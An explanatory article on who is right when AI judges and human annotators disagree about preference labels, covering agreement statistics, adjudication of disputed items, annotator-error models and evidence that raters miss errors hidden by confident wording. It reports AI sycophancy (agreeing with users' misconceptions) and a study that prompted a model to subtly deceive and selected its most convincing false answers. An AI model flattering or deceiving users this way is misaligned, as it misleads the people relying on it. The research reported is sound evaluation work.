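# Who is right when AI judges and human annotators disagree about which response is better

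## What does it mean for a preference label to be right?

A preference label marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, or marks them as tied. Language model developers use these labels for training and evaluation. In training, they fit a separate reward model to the labels so that it can score any response, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In evaluation, they count how often each model's responses win and use the counts to rank the models. The company Arena, which runs the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes and has trained a text reward model on millions of those votes. In October 2026 it also reported using five million votes to train image-generation models.

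The labels come from people or from other models. Many of the people are crowdworkers, who are paid, usually find the work through a platform, and have no certified expertise in the subject. Some projects choose expert annotators instead. Arena's voters are unpaid users who compare answers to their own questions. An AI judge is a language model prompted to pick the better response or to score a response. AI judges are popular largely because they are cheap. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) paid about $157 for more than 50,000 verdicts from five models, while a well-known human study from 2023 paid its annotators about a dollar a question.

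AI judges and human annotators often label the same comparison differently, making it a disputed item. A label can be "right" in at least three senses, and even on ordinary examples it can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

### One pair of responses, three standards

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a useful example. The prompt asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Response A gives the answer, 19, in a single sentence. Response B splits the inequality into two cases, correctly arrives at −15 < x < 5, and lists the integers from −14 to 4, but counts 20 of them when there are 19. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose B. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question without the two responses, it answered 19.

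If "right" means picking the correct answer, the right label is A, and anyone can confirm this by counting. This strict standard covers only some comparisons. It requires an answer that an answer key, a proof or running code can check, and it doesn't determine a winner when both responses are correct or both are wrong. Zheng and colleagues also print a logic puzzle about the price of oranges in which both responses reach the same wrong conclusion. GPT-4 chose the one it found clearer.

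"Right" can also mean consistent with the written guidelines, in which case rewording the guidelines can turn an arguable label into a clearly wrong one. Under the general instructions in the 2023 study, the judge should choose the response that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. The judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, with no weights given, and should not be swayed by length. On the inequality pair, accuracy favours A while depth and detail favour B, so an annotator could make a case for B. The study's separate prompt for mathematics lists only correctness and helpfulness, and requires the judge to solve the problem before comparing the responses. GPT-4 had that prompt when it chose B, so its label was wrong under the guidelines as well as mathematically.

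Another standard is what the person who asked wanted. Someone who needs a number for a worksheet wants A. A student revising absolute values might learn more from B, whose method is sound until the final count, than from a bare 19 that she could not reproduce. For her, the label B could be right even though B's answer is wrong.

The student's own vote would not quite settle what she wanted, because people ask questions when they don't know the answers. If she wanted a reliable worked solution, she might still vote for B simply because she did not recount the list. She would then have mislabeled her own comparison, which is a problem for anyone who treats users' votes as the final word on what users want.

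The standard for a right label depends on where the dataset came from. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in AI judges, separates data whose labels are recorded human preferences, such as Arena votes, from data where a benchmark supplies the reference choice. Arena's users vote on personal preference, so it makes little sense to say that one of them misapplied a rubric. A crowdworker, by contrast, is paid to apply guidelines to prompts someone else wrote, and can only guess what that person wanted. A judge and a voter can therefore disagree and both be right by their own standards, as when the judge's prompt stresses correctness and the voter likes a friendly explanation.

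### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

Most studies start by measuring the agreement rate, which is the share of items that two labellers label the same way, rather than by asking who is right. This rate is hard to interpret alone because some agreement is luck. Two people choosing at random between A and B would agree about half the time, or about a third of the time if they could also choose a tie.

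Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement that chance would produce. Then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The probability that both labellers choose a given label by chance is the share of items on which one uses it times the share on which the other does. P_e is the sum of these probabilities over all possible labels. If two labellers each choose A for half the items and B for the other half, and they agree on 74% of items, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.74 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would give, and a negative value means less.

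Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which both labellers use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items by chance alone, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judge with the best average score matched the human labels 68.8% of the time. A baseline that always gave the most common human label reached 66.0%. On safety and truthfulness, most of the human labels were ties, and the judges called ties less often than the annotators did. For safety in Yoruba, three judges matched the human labels on 6% of items because they almost always picked one response as better. Those judges and the annotators mostly disagreed about when two responses are close enough to call equal, rather than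 about which response is better.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) points out that when one model wins most of the comparisons, kappa can be low even though the labellers agree on most items. It helps to see the raw agreement rate alongside kappa.

A third statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, extends the idea to any number of labellers and allows for missing labels. It is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also give some disagreements more weight than others, so that a disagreement between A and a tie counts for less than one between A and B.

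Careful annotators can agree closely when they are given the correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three annotators scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. The annotators had degrees and relevant expertise, and had to pass a 350-task pilot. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801. Agreement on open-ended preferences is usually much lower.

### The MT-Bench figures

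The most often quoted numbers on AI judges and human labels come from Zheng and colleagues. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories ranging from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them. The researchers collected around 3,000 votes from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom they counted as experts. The labellers followed instructions similar to GPT-4's prompt and could see a reference solution for some questions.

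GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped. If its verdict changed, the researchers counted it as a tie. They then compared the chance that GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen labeller to the chance that two labellers agreed with each other.

| Votes compared | GPT-4 and a labeller | Two labellers |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Second turn, ties left out | 85% | 82% |
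| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 67% |

The top row leaves out ties, which removes over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the labellers (1,343 fall to 859 on the first turn), presumably the hard ones. That row made the study famous because it seems to show GPT-4 agreeing with people more often than people agree with each other. With ties included, agreement drops to about two thirds for GPT-4 and humans alike, and GPT-4's small lead disappears on the second turn. The top-row figures are still used as a yardstick. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, compares its own judges with the 63% and the 81%.

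There is also a statistical reason to expect a consistent judge to agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each labeller independently picks the more popular response 90% of the time. Two labellers agree when both pick it or both miss it, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. A judge that always picked the popular response would agree with each of them 90% of the time. It could do this without any knowledge the labellers lack, just by avoiding their random error, meaning mistakes that vary from one labeller to the next and shrink when labels are pooled.

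Zheng and colleagues recognised the problem and also compared GPT-4 and each labeller with the labellers' majority vote. On first-turn items without ties, a single labeller matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time. The labellers are ahead by this measure, but their score is inflated because each labeller's own vote counts towards the majority.

Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalyzed these data in 2025. They kept the 761 comparisons with at least two human votes and reported a raw agreement of 0.827 between humans but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. They take the gap as evidence that chance inflates raw agreement, which is partly true, but the two figures also measure different things. Their raw figure measures agreement with the majority vote, and it is close to the 81% and 83% that Zheng and colleagues found for agreement with the majority when ties were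 counted. Alpha compares individual votes with one another. If two people agree on about 65% of items and use three labels equally often, correcting for chance gives roughly 0.48. The low alpha is therefore about what one would expect from the "ties counted" rows of the original study.

Measured by alpha, GPT-4's agreement with the labellers was 0.396, and Qwen 3, the best of three newer judges, reached 0.426. Both are below the human–human figure, so whether GPT-4 "matches human agreement" depends a good deal on the statistic.

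### Why agreement cannot show who is right

Suppose a judge and an annotator each choose between two responses, one of which is correct. The judge is right 90% of the time, the annotator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they agree on 74%.

If the annotator is instead right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, the agreement rate is still 74%. For accuracies p and q, the rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which stays the same when p and q are swapped. Two labellers who are each right a little under 85% of the time would also agree 74% of the time, as would two who are right 10% and 20% of the time. Kappa does not distinguish these cases either, because it is 0.48 in all of them if the correct response is equally often A and B.

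Swapping the accuracies does change who is usually right when the judge and annotator disagree. In the original example, they differ on 26% of items. The judge is right on 18 of those 26 points and the annotator on the other 8, so the judge is right in about 69% of disagreements. With the accuracies swapped, the annotator is right in 69% of them, but a table of agreement rates would look the same. If GPT-4 miscounted and chose B on the inequality pair while an annotator chose A, the table would include one disagreement, just as it would if the annotator had miscounted instead.

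High agreement is only weak evidence that labels are right, because real labellers do not err independently. A page of confidently written working, for example, can mislead both a hurried person and a language model. If two labellers are each right 80% of the time and make identical mistakes, they agree on every label, and a fifth of those labels are wrong. Mistakes that lean the same way each time are called systematic error, and adding labellers who share them does not remove them.

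### How often current judges and voters differ

In a November 2026 study, Han and Kim ran five recent judges on 4,000 Arena comparisons: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each human label was a single vote by an Arena user, cast from April to July 2025. Kappa between judge and voter ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, with a median of 0.22.

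That figure is low partly because the researchers dropped human ties but let the judges declare them, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Sonnet 5.5, the median judge, tied on 13% of comparisons. If the left and right responses win equally often, its kappa corresponds to agreeing with the voter on about 56% of all comparisons, and on about 64% of those where it picked a side.

In 2023 GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters on 87% of non-tied comparisons. Much of the fall since then is probably due to the models being more evenly matched, so it doesn't show that judges or voters have got worse. The 2023 sample mixed GPT-4 with much weaker models such as LLaMA-13B and Dolly-12B, while the nine systems in the newer sample are all strong. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs.

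The choice of human labellers matters too. On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from both crowdworkers and screened experts, *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that three AI judges agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. It also reports that the experts often disagreed with each other.

Han and Kim describe a stricter test by Arena's own team, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Random error by the judges is unlikely to explain much of that disagreement, but the judges could easily share a systematic error, and a single user's vote can be careless or idiosyncratic. Han and Kim's own results have the same ambiguity. When three of their judges each picked a side, all three opposed the voter on 15.8% of comparisons, compared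 with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. One vote per comparison isn't enough to tell whether the judges shared a bias or the voter made an odd choice.

The two larger Anthropic models in that study agreed with voters less than Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though they did not test this. If so, some of the judges with the lowest agreement scores could be picking the correct answer most often.

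## How can a disputed label be settled?

Researchers can settle a disputed label by checking the responses against a verifiable answer, asking a new assessor or an expert, collecting and pooling more annotations, or asking the first annotator to reconsider. Whoever or whatever makes the decision is called the adjudicator. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new diagnostic test disagrees with an older, imperfect one, and some of their results apply directly here.

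### Five ways to decide

A verifiable answer gives the strongest evidence about correctness. If a judge prefers a proof with a false step to a valid one, it is wrong about the mathematics, however many people would make the same choice. But a verifiable answer can settle a dispute only when exactly one response is correct, and even then it doesn't settle which response is better in other ways.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap AI judge called JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6, and rechecked benchmark labels that either judge contradicted. On HaluEval, a benchmark that marks answers as supported or unsupported by a given text, both judges contradicted the label on 26 of 240 answers. The people who rechecked these labels sided with the judges on 24 of the 26, which would have counted as errors by both judges under the original key.

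An assessor who gave neither of the original labels can decide almost any pair. If the assessor sides with the judge in most disputes, another person following the same instructions would probably have given the judge's label more often than the annotator's. This is evidence about which label is correct only if the assessor is usually right on these items, which are probably harder than average.

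A 2026 medical study shows why a third opinion on a disputed label should be treated with caution. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers ran a third test on samples where a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with the comparison test. The third test matched the new one on 55 of 86 disputed results and the comparison test on 31. Because the third test had its own design and sensitivity, and they had run it only on disputed samples, the researchers left every original result unchanged and did not conclude that the new test was right 64% of the time.

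An expert should make fewer factual mistakes than a crowdworker, but may not be better at judging other qualities. A physician can tell which of two answers gives the safer dose, for example, but may be no better than a patient at telling which is easier to follow. If researchers treat the expert as infallible, then whenever the expert is mistaken, they will mark the AI judge or annotator who was right as wrong.

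Collecting more annotations and taking a majority vote reduces random error. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. But suppose one response contains a confident, well-presented mistake, and each annotator has only a 30% chance of noticing it. The majority of five is then right just 16% of the time, so on that pair the vote is less reliable than a single annotator.

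On matters of taste, a majority vote measures what most annotators prefer, and the person who asked the question may be in the minority. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many items have no single correct label, because the criteria are ambiguous or the raters have principled disagreements. In its experiments, scoring judges against one pooled label per item, as is usual, sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one alternative methods selected.

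Asking the first annotator to reconsider can catch slips, such as a miscounted list or a click on the wrong button. It is much less likely to catch a misconception, because the annotator still holds it. If researchers also show the annotator the judge's label, the annotator may change their answer out of deference to the judge.

If annotators reconsider only the disputed items, their agreement with the judge cannot fall, because with two options any change turns a disagreement into an agreement. An annotator who disagrees with the judge on 26% of items and flips a coin for each of those would raise the agreement rate from 74% to about 87%. Asking annotators to reconsider some agreed items as well would show how often they change their minds even when the judge agreed with them.

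### What the disputed items can show on their own

Suppose there are two options, with no ties, and one of them is correct for every item. Let D be the share of all items that are disputed, and r the share of disputed items on which the judge is right. When the judge and the annotator agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the agreed items contribute equally to their accuracies. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. This gives

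judge accuracy − annotator accuracy = rD − (1 − r)D = (2r − 1)D

In the earlier example, the judge is 90% accurate, the annotator is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26% of comparisons (D = 0.26), and the judge is right in 69% of those disagreements (r = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69). These values give a difference in accuracy of 0.10, which matches the gap between 90% and 80%.

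Researchers who measure D and r directly can use the formula no matter how strongly the errors are correlated. The example assumed independent errors only to calculate D and r. If ties are allowed, both labels in a dispute can be wrong, and 2r − 1 becomes the share of disputes in which the judge is right minus the share in which the annotator is right.

Readers can easily misread r. In the example, the annotator is wrong on 69% of disputed items but on only 20% of all items, so the 69% does not show that most human labels are wrong.

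Examining disputes also can't uncover mistakes that the judge and the annotator share, because they agree on those items. Let w be the share of all items that both get wrong. The judge's accuracy is 1 − w − (1 − r)D and the annotator's is 1 − w − rD. In the table, D stays at 0.26 and r at 0.69, and only w changes.

| Items both get wrong | Judge accuracy | Annotator accuracy | Judge's score on "corrected" labels |
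|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| 20% | 72% | 62% | 92% |
| 40% | 52% | 42% | 92% |

The last column shows the judge's score after researchers correct the annotator's labels wherever the adjudicator sided with the judge. The judge gets credit for the 74% of items on which it agreed with the annotator and the 18% on which the adjudicator sided with it, so it scores 92% whether its true accuracy is 90% or 52%.

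Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against it in its statistical guidance on diagnostic studies and gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, including 7 that both get wrong. On the other 9, an accurate reference test matches the new test on 8. Correcting the older test's results for those 8 raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test was right for only 212 patients, or 96.4%.

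According to the FDA, resolving disputes with a reference test can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. This is true of the ratio of errors. From the disputes alone, the older test appears to make eight times as many mistakes as the new one, but with the shared mistakes included, the totals are 15 and 8, less than twice as many. The FDA's statement is slightly too strong for overall accuracy, because the formula gives the exact difference, which is 7 patients out of 220, or 3.2 percentage points.

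Measuring absolute accuracy therefore requires checking a sample of agreed items too. Suppose researchers in the 90%/80% example check 100 randomly chosen agreed items and find that 3 are wrong. A 95% confidence interval for the error rate among agreed items runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If they have settled the disputes exactly, this puts the judge's accuracy between about 86% and 92%, so even this modest sample is enough to rule out the lower rows of the table.

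### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

So far the adjudicator has always been right. Now let the adjudicator be right on a share c of disputed items, and assume that the chance of a mistake is the same whichever side is right. The adjudicator sides with the judge either because the judge is right and the adjudicator sees it, or because the annotator is right and the adjudicator gets it wrong. The observed share of disputes that the judge wins is

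s = rc + (1 − r)(1 − c)

With c = 0.8, a true share of 0.69 appears as about 0.62. Putting 0.62 straight into the accuracy formula would give a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Mistakes of this kind pull the result towards an even split, but as long as c is above 0.5, only sampling noise can change who is ahead.

If researchers know c, they can recover the true share by rearranging the equation:

r = (s + c − 1) / (2c − 1)

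Here the result is (0.615 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.69. A result below 0 or above 1 means the sample was too small or the assumptions were wrong.

Epidemiologists use a more general version, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, with error rates estimated from a calibration set whose correct labels are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation. The general version allows the adjudicator to be better at recognising one side's correct labels than the other's. Let q₁ be the chance of siding with the judge when the judge is right, and q₀ the chance of siding with the annotator when the annotator is right. Then

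r = (s + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The correction is unreliable when the adjudicator is not much better than chance, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. With 200 disputed items and c = 0.8, a 95% interval for r in the running example is roughly 0.58 to 0.80. With c = 0.6, it runs from about 0.35 to the maximum of 1, which is too wide to show which side was right more often. These intervals assume that c is known exactly, and estimating it adds more uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a weak assessor also magnifies any bias in the estimated error rates. This is especially risky when researchers compare two models using one set of error rates that doesn't fit both.

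An adjudicator who shares one side's mistakes can reverse the result. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the annotator is right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, the judge is right in only 31% of disputes. An adjudicator who shares many of the judge's errors might recognise 80% of the judge's correct labels but only 40% of the annotator's. The judge would then appear to win 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.6 = 66% of disputes. If researchers assume that c is 0.8 in both directions and apply the simple correction, the estimate rises to 77%, even further from the true 31%.

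This could easily happen when the adjudicator is another language model, since AI judges can share errors. It could also happen in the annotator's favour if the adjudicator is another crowdworker who is under the same time pressure and also likes tidy formatting. The general formula would correct for it, but only if researchers can estimate q₁ and q₀ well from some disputed items whose answers are known.

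### Designing a study of disputed items

An adjudicator who knows which label came from an AI model may trust or distrust it for that reason. Blind adjudication removes this influence. In their check of the JEV and GPT-6 verdicts, Li and colleagues hid the benchmark labels and the judges' outputs, and used a fixed rule to swap the order of some response pairs. They also hid which items were disputed. An adjudicator who knows that every item is a dispute may start looking for faults in the original label.

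Mixing in control items, on which the original labels agree, helps hide which items are disputed and can expose a careless adjudicator. Li and colleagues included 20 controls among 183 items. The final decisions confirmed the benchmark label on 18 controls and were indecisive on the other 2. This is a useful check on the adjudication, but 20 items are too few to measure shared errors precisely. Even if a random sample of 20 agreed items contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 14%. Controls can also help estimate c if researchers know the correct answers, although easy controls will overstate the adjudicator's accuracy on disputed items.

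Some disputes have no winner, and adjudicators need a way to say so. Li and colleagues let them mark both responses as acceptable, mark neither as acceptable, or say that they could not tell. Of the 183 final decisions, 36 fell into one of these categories. Without such options, adjudicators have to guess, which pulls the result towards an even split. A study that offers them needs to report the undecided items as well as the wins, because the judge's win rate depends on whether those items are counted. If the judge wins 50 of 100 disputes, the annotator wins 30 and 20 remain undecided, the judge has won 50% of all disputes but 62.5% of those with a winner.

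Readers also need to know who the adjudicators were. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies that use AI judges, asks researchers to describe their own backgrounds and the context of the evaluation. It cites earlier work on data from marginalised communities, in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity strongly disagreed with those who were not.

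In the JEV study, a member of the research team labelled all 183 items. The protocol called for a second person to do the same, but the team used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 instead. One of the paper's authors, who had seen the overall results but not the item-level answers, then decided the 39 items on which the two differed. Li and colleagues disclose all this and point out that Claude may have some of the same failings as the judges under study. The procedure has the same weakness as discrepant resolution, because nobody rechecked the items on which the person and Claude agreed.

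Finally, r depends on which items the researchers sample. A judge might win 80% of disputes about mathematics and 45% of disputes about writing. In a sample with equal numbers of each, it would win 62.5%. But if only a tenth of real disputes are about mathematics, it would win 48.5% of them overall, making it slightly worse than the annotators. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the results to match the real proportions. It is more difficult to correct for leaving out hard cases. The FDA calls the resulting distortion spectrum bias and warns that it makes a test look better than it will be in practice.

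### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A simple majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the true answers. They applied the method to medical records, where clinicians can record different answers for the same patient.

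The model assumes that each item has one true label. Its unknowns are how common each true label is and, for each true label, how likely each labeller is to give each possible answer. In preference data, the second set would include the chance that an annotator picks A when A is better and the chance that they pick A when B is better. This allows for habits such as favouring whichever response appears first.

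Researchers usually start by taking the majority vote on each item as a rough guess at its true label. They use these guesses to estimate how common each true label is and how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake. They then use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item, giving more weight to the more reliable labellers. They repeat these two steps until the estimates stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method when several models label the same items and may have different biases.

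For an item i, the second calculation is

P(true label is k) ∝ (frequency of k) × (product over labellers of the chance of each one's label if k is true)

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the answer goes against the majority. Category 1 accounts for 20% of items and category 2 for 80%. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. If category 1 is true, the chances of these three labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10. If category 2 is true, they are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80. The two products are

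- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, even though it lost the vote two to one. The probability is this high partly because category 2 is more common. In preference data with randomly ordered responses, A and B should be about equally common, so the same votes would give category 2 a probability of 66%.

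The method can't settle a dispute between one judge and one annotator. With two options, they can produce four combinations of labels, which give three independent frequencies. The model has five unknowns: how often response A is better, and two error rates for each labeller. A third labeller raises both the independent frequencies and the unknowns to seven, so at least three labellers are needed to estimate everything.

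Adding labellers doesn't help if they share the same mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to AI judges, notes that the model assumes labellers err independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose researchers pool three AI judges with one human annotator, and all three judges prefer the same confident but wrong answers. The model will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy, rate the annotator as unreliable, and give less weight to the one labeller who was right. The output would look like an impartial finding that the human was wrong.

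Later models relax some of the assumptions. GLAD gives each labeller an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct label to 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)). *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes others, including CARE, which models correlated errors among judges. These are improvements, but researchers still have to choose a model, and the data may not show which choice is right. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same results equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy, so it recommends reporting a range of estimates under different assumptions.

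### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who only want to know whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator don't need to settle each dispute. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for testing whether the judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of the group's members does.

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the AI judge labels them too.
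2. The researchers set one annotator aside. For each item, they calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the excluded annotator.
3. The judge scores a point if its share is at least as high as the annotator's, and the annotator scores a point if the reverse is true. If the shares are equal, both score. Averaging over items gives ρ_f for the judge and ρ_h for the annotator.
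4. A t-test checks whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the AI judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researchers repeat this for every annotator and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose three annotators choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A. Setting aside the third annotator leaves two who chose A. The judge agrees with both and the third annotator agrees with neither, so only the judge scores. Setting aside the first annotator leaves one who chose A and one who chose B. The judge and the first annotator each agree with one of them, so both score.

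With ε = 0.2, a judge can pass even if its score is somewhat below the annotators', so passing does not mean that the judge is better than they are. The test also doesn't measure correctness. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge always reproduces the majority vote. If the majority prefers a response with a wrong answer, a judge that catches the mistake loses points.

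They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons behind the well-known 2023 agreement figures. GPT-4o came closest there, matching the human majority on 68% of items. These are old models, and the MT-Bench sample had only 120 items, with about two expert labels each, so setting one expert aside usually left only one other to represent the group.

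Calderon and colleagues warn that weak annotators can make a judge look good. In their simulations, each labeller ignores the true label some of the time and picks at random instead. When the annotators did this much more often than the judge, the judge could pass even with ε set to zero. Noisy labels also make the test less sensitive, so a mediocre judge won't necessarily benefit. Still, a researcher who wanted a judge to pass could recruit poor annotators. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe their annotators and always report how well they agree. If agreement is low, they recommend a smaller ε and more items.

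Other versions of the test compare the judge and each annotator with a single expert or an answer key. With an answer key and ε = 0, the test shows how many annotators the judge outperforms. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

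## How often do human annotators prefer the wrong answer?

Researchers can check human labels against the facts when a question has an answer key or when they have planted an error in one of the responses. Reported error rates range from about 9%, for votes on a scientific comparison site, to more than 40%, for people who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. In some of these studies, annotators choose the better response, while in others they judge whether a single response is correct. Judging correctness shows more directly what annotators miss, because people can prefer a response despite noticing a mistake in it.

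### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark whether each of ten kinds of error was present in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. The errors included factual mistakes, refusals to answer, repetition, and inconsistency with the material in the prompt. The crowdworkers came from the platform Prolific, spoke English natively and had 100% approval ratings on earlier tasks. A separate group gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

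The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less effect. This could mean that the scorers cared little about accuracy, or that they didn't notice the errors.

Another result suggests that people form a general impression first and then judge the details to match. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a response the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false.

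In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers annotated 1,500 of these responses, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 of those themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
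|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words, simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words, technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the lowest error rate for the authoritative responses, but the researchers' check found the second-highest rate there. If the checked subset was representative, the crowdworkers caught at most a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and a tenth of those in authoritative ones, even if every error they marked was real. In the cautious responses, they could have caught more than half. Complex language had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

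These gaps are large, but their exact size is uncertain. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so 24.6% represents around 14 responses. They also used the crowdworkers' most common answer as the label for each response. If one crowdworker in four spotted an error, the pooled label was still "no error", so individual crowdworkers may have caught more errors than the table shows.

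The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which is not especially low for this kind of work. But they earned a fixed 60p for each pair of responses, so every search reduced their hourly pay.

### Style without the knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned smaller models on published ChatGPT conversations to make them imitate ChatGPT. On 255 prompts, 71 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers rated each pair, and by majority vote they rated about 70% of the imitation responses as good as ChatGPT's or better.

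The imitation models had not become more knowledgeable. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest model scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Their style had changed. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time and the imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of responses with an authoritative tone, as classified by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, both ChatGPT and the imitation explain the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitation's is completely wrong.

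Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time mistake this style for accuracy. Hosking's experiment makes that plausible, but the imitation study doesn't show how often it happened, because nobody counted how many of the preferred responses contained errors. The 255 prompts were not the Natural Questions items, and a model that knows less trivia can still write a good email. The 70% also includes ties. GPT-4 also rated the imitations highly, and its judgments showed the same trends as the human ones.

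Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Samia Kabir and colleagues. People in the study preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These figures don't show how often people chose a wrong answer over a correct one, because the errors may have been concentrated in the answers they rejected.

### Agreement with a false belief

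*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tests preferences more directly. Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with something false. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, including the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they generated a response that corrected the user and explained why, and another that argued for the misconception. To make the false response convincing, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and used a reward model to select the best.

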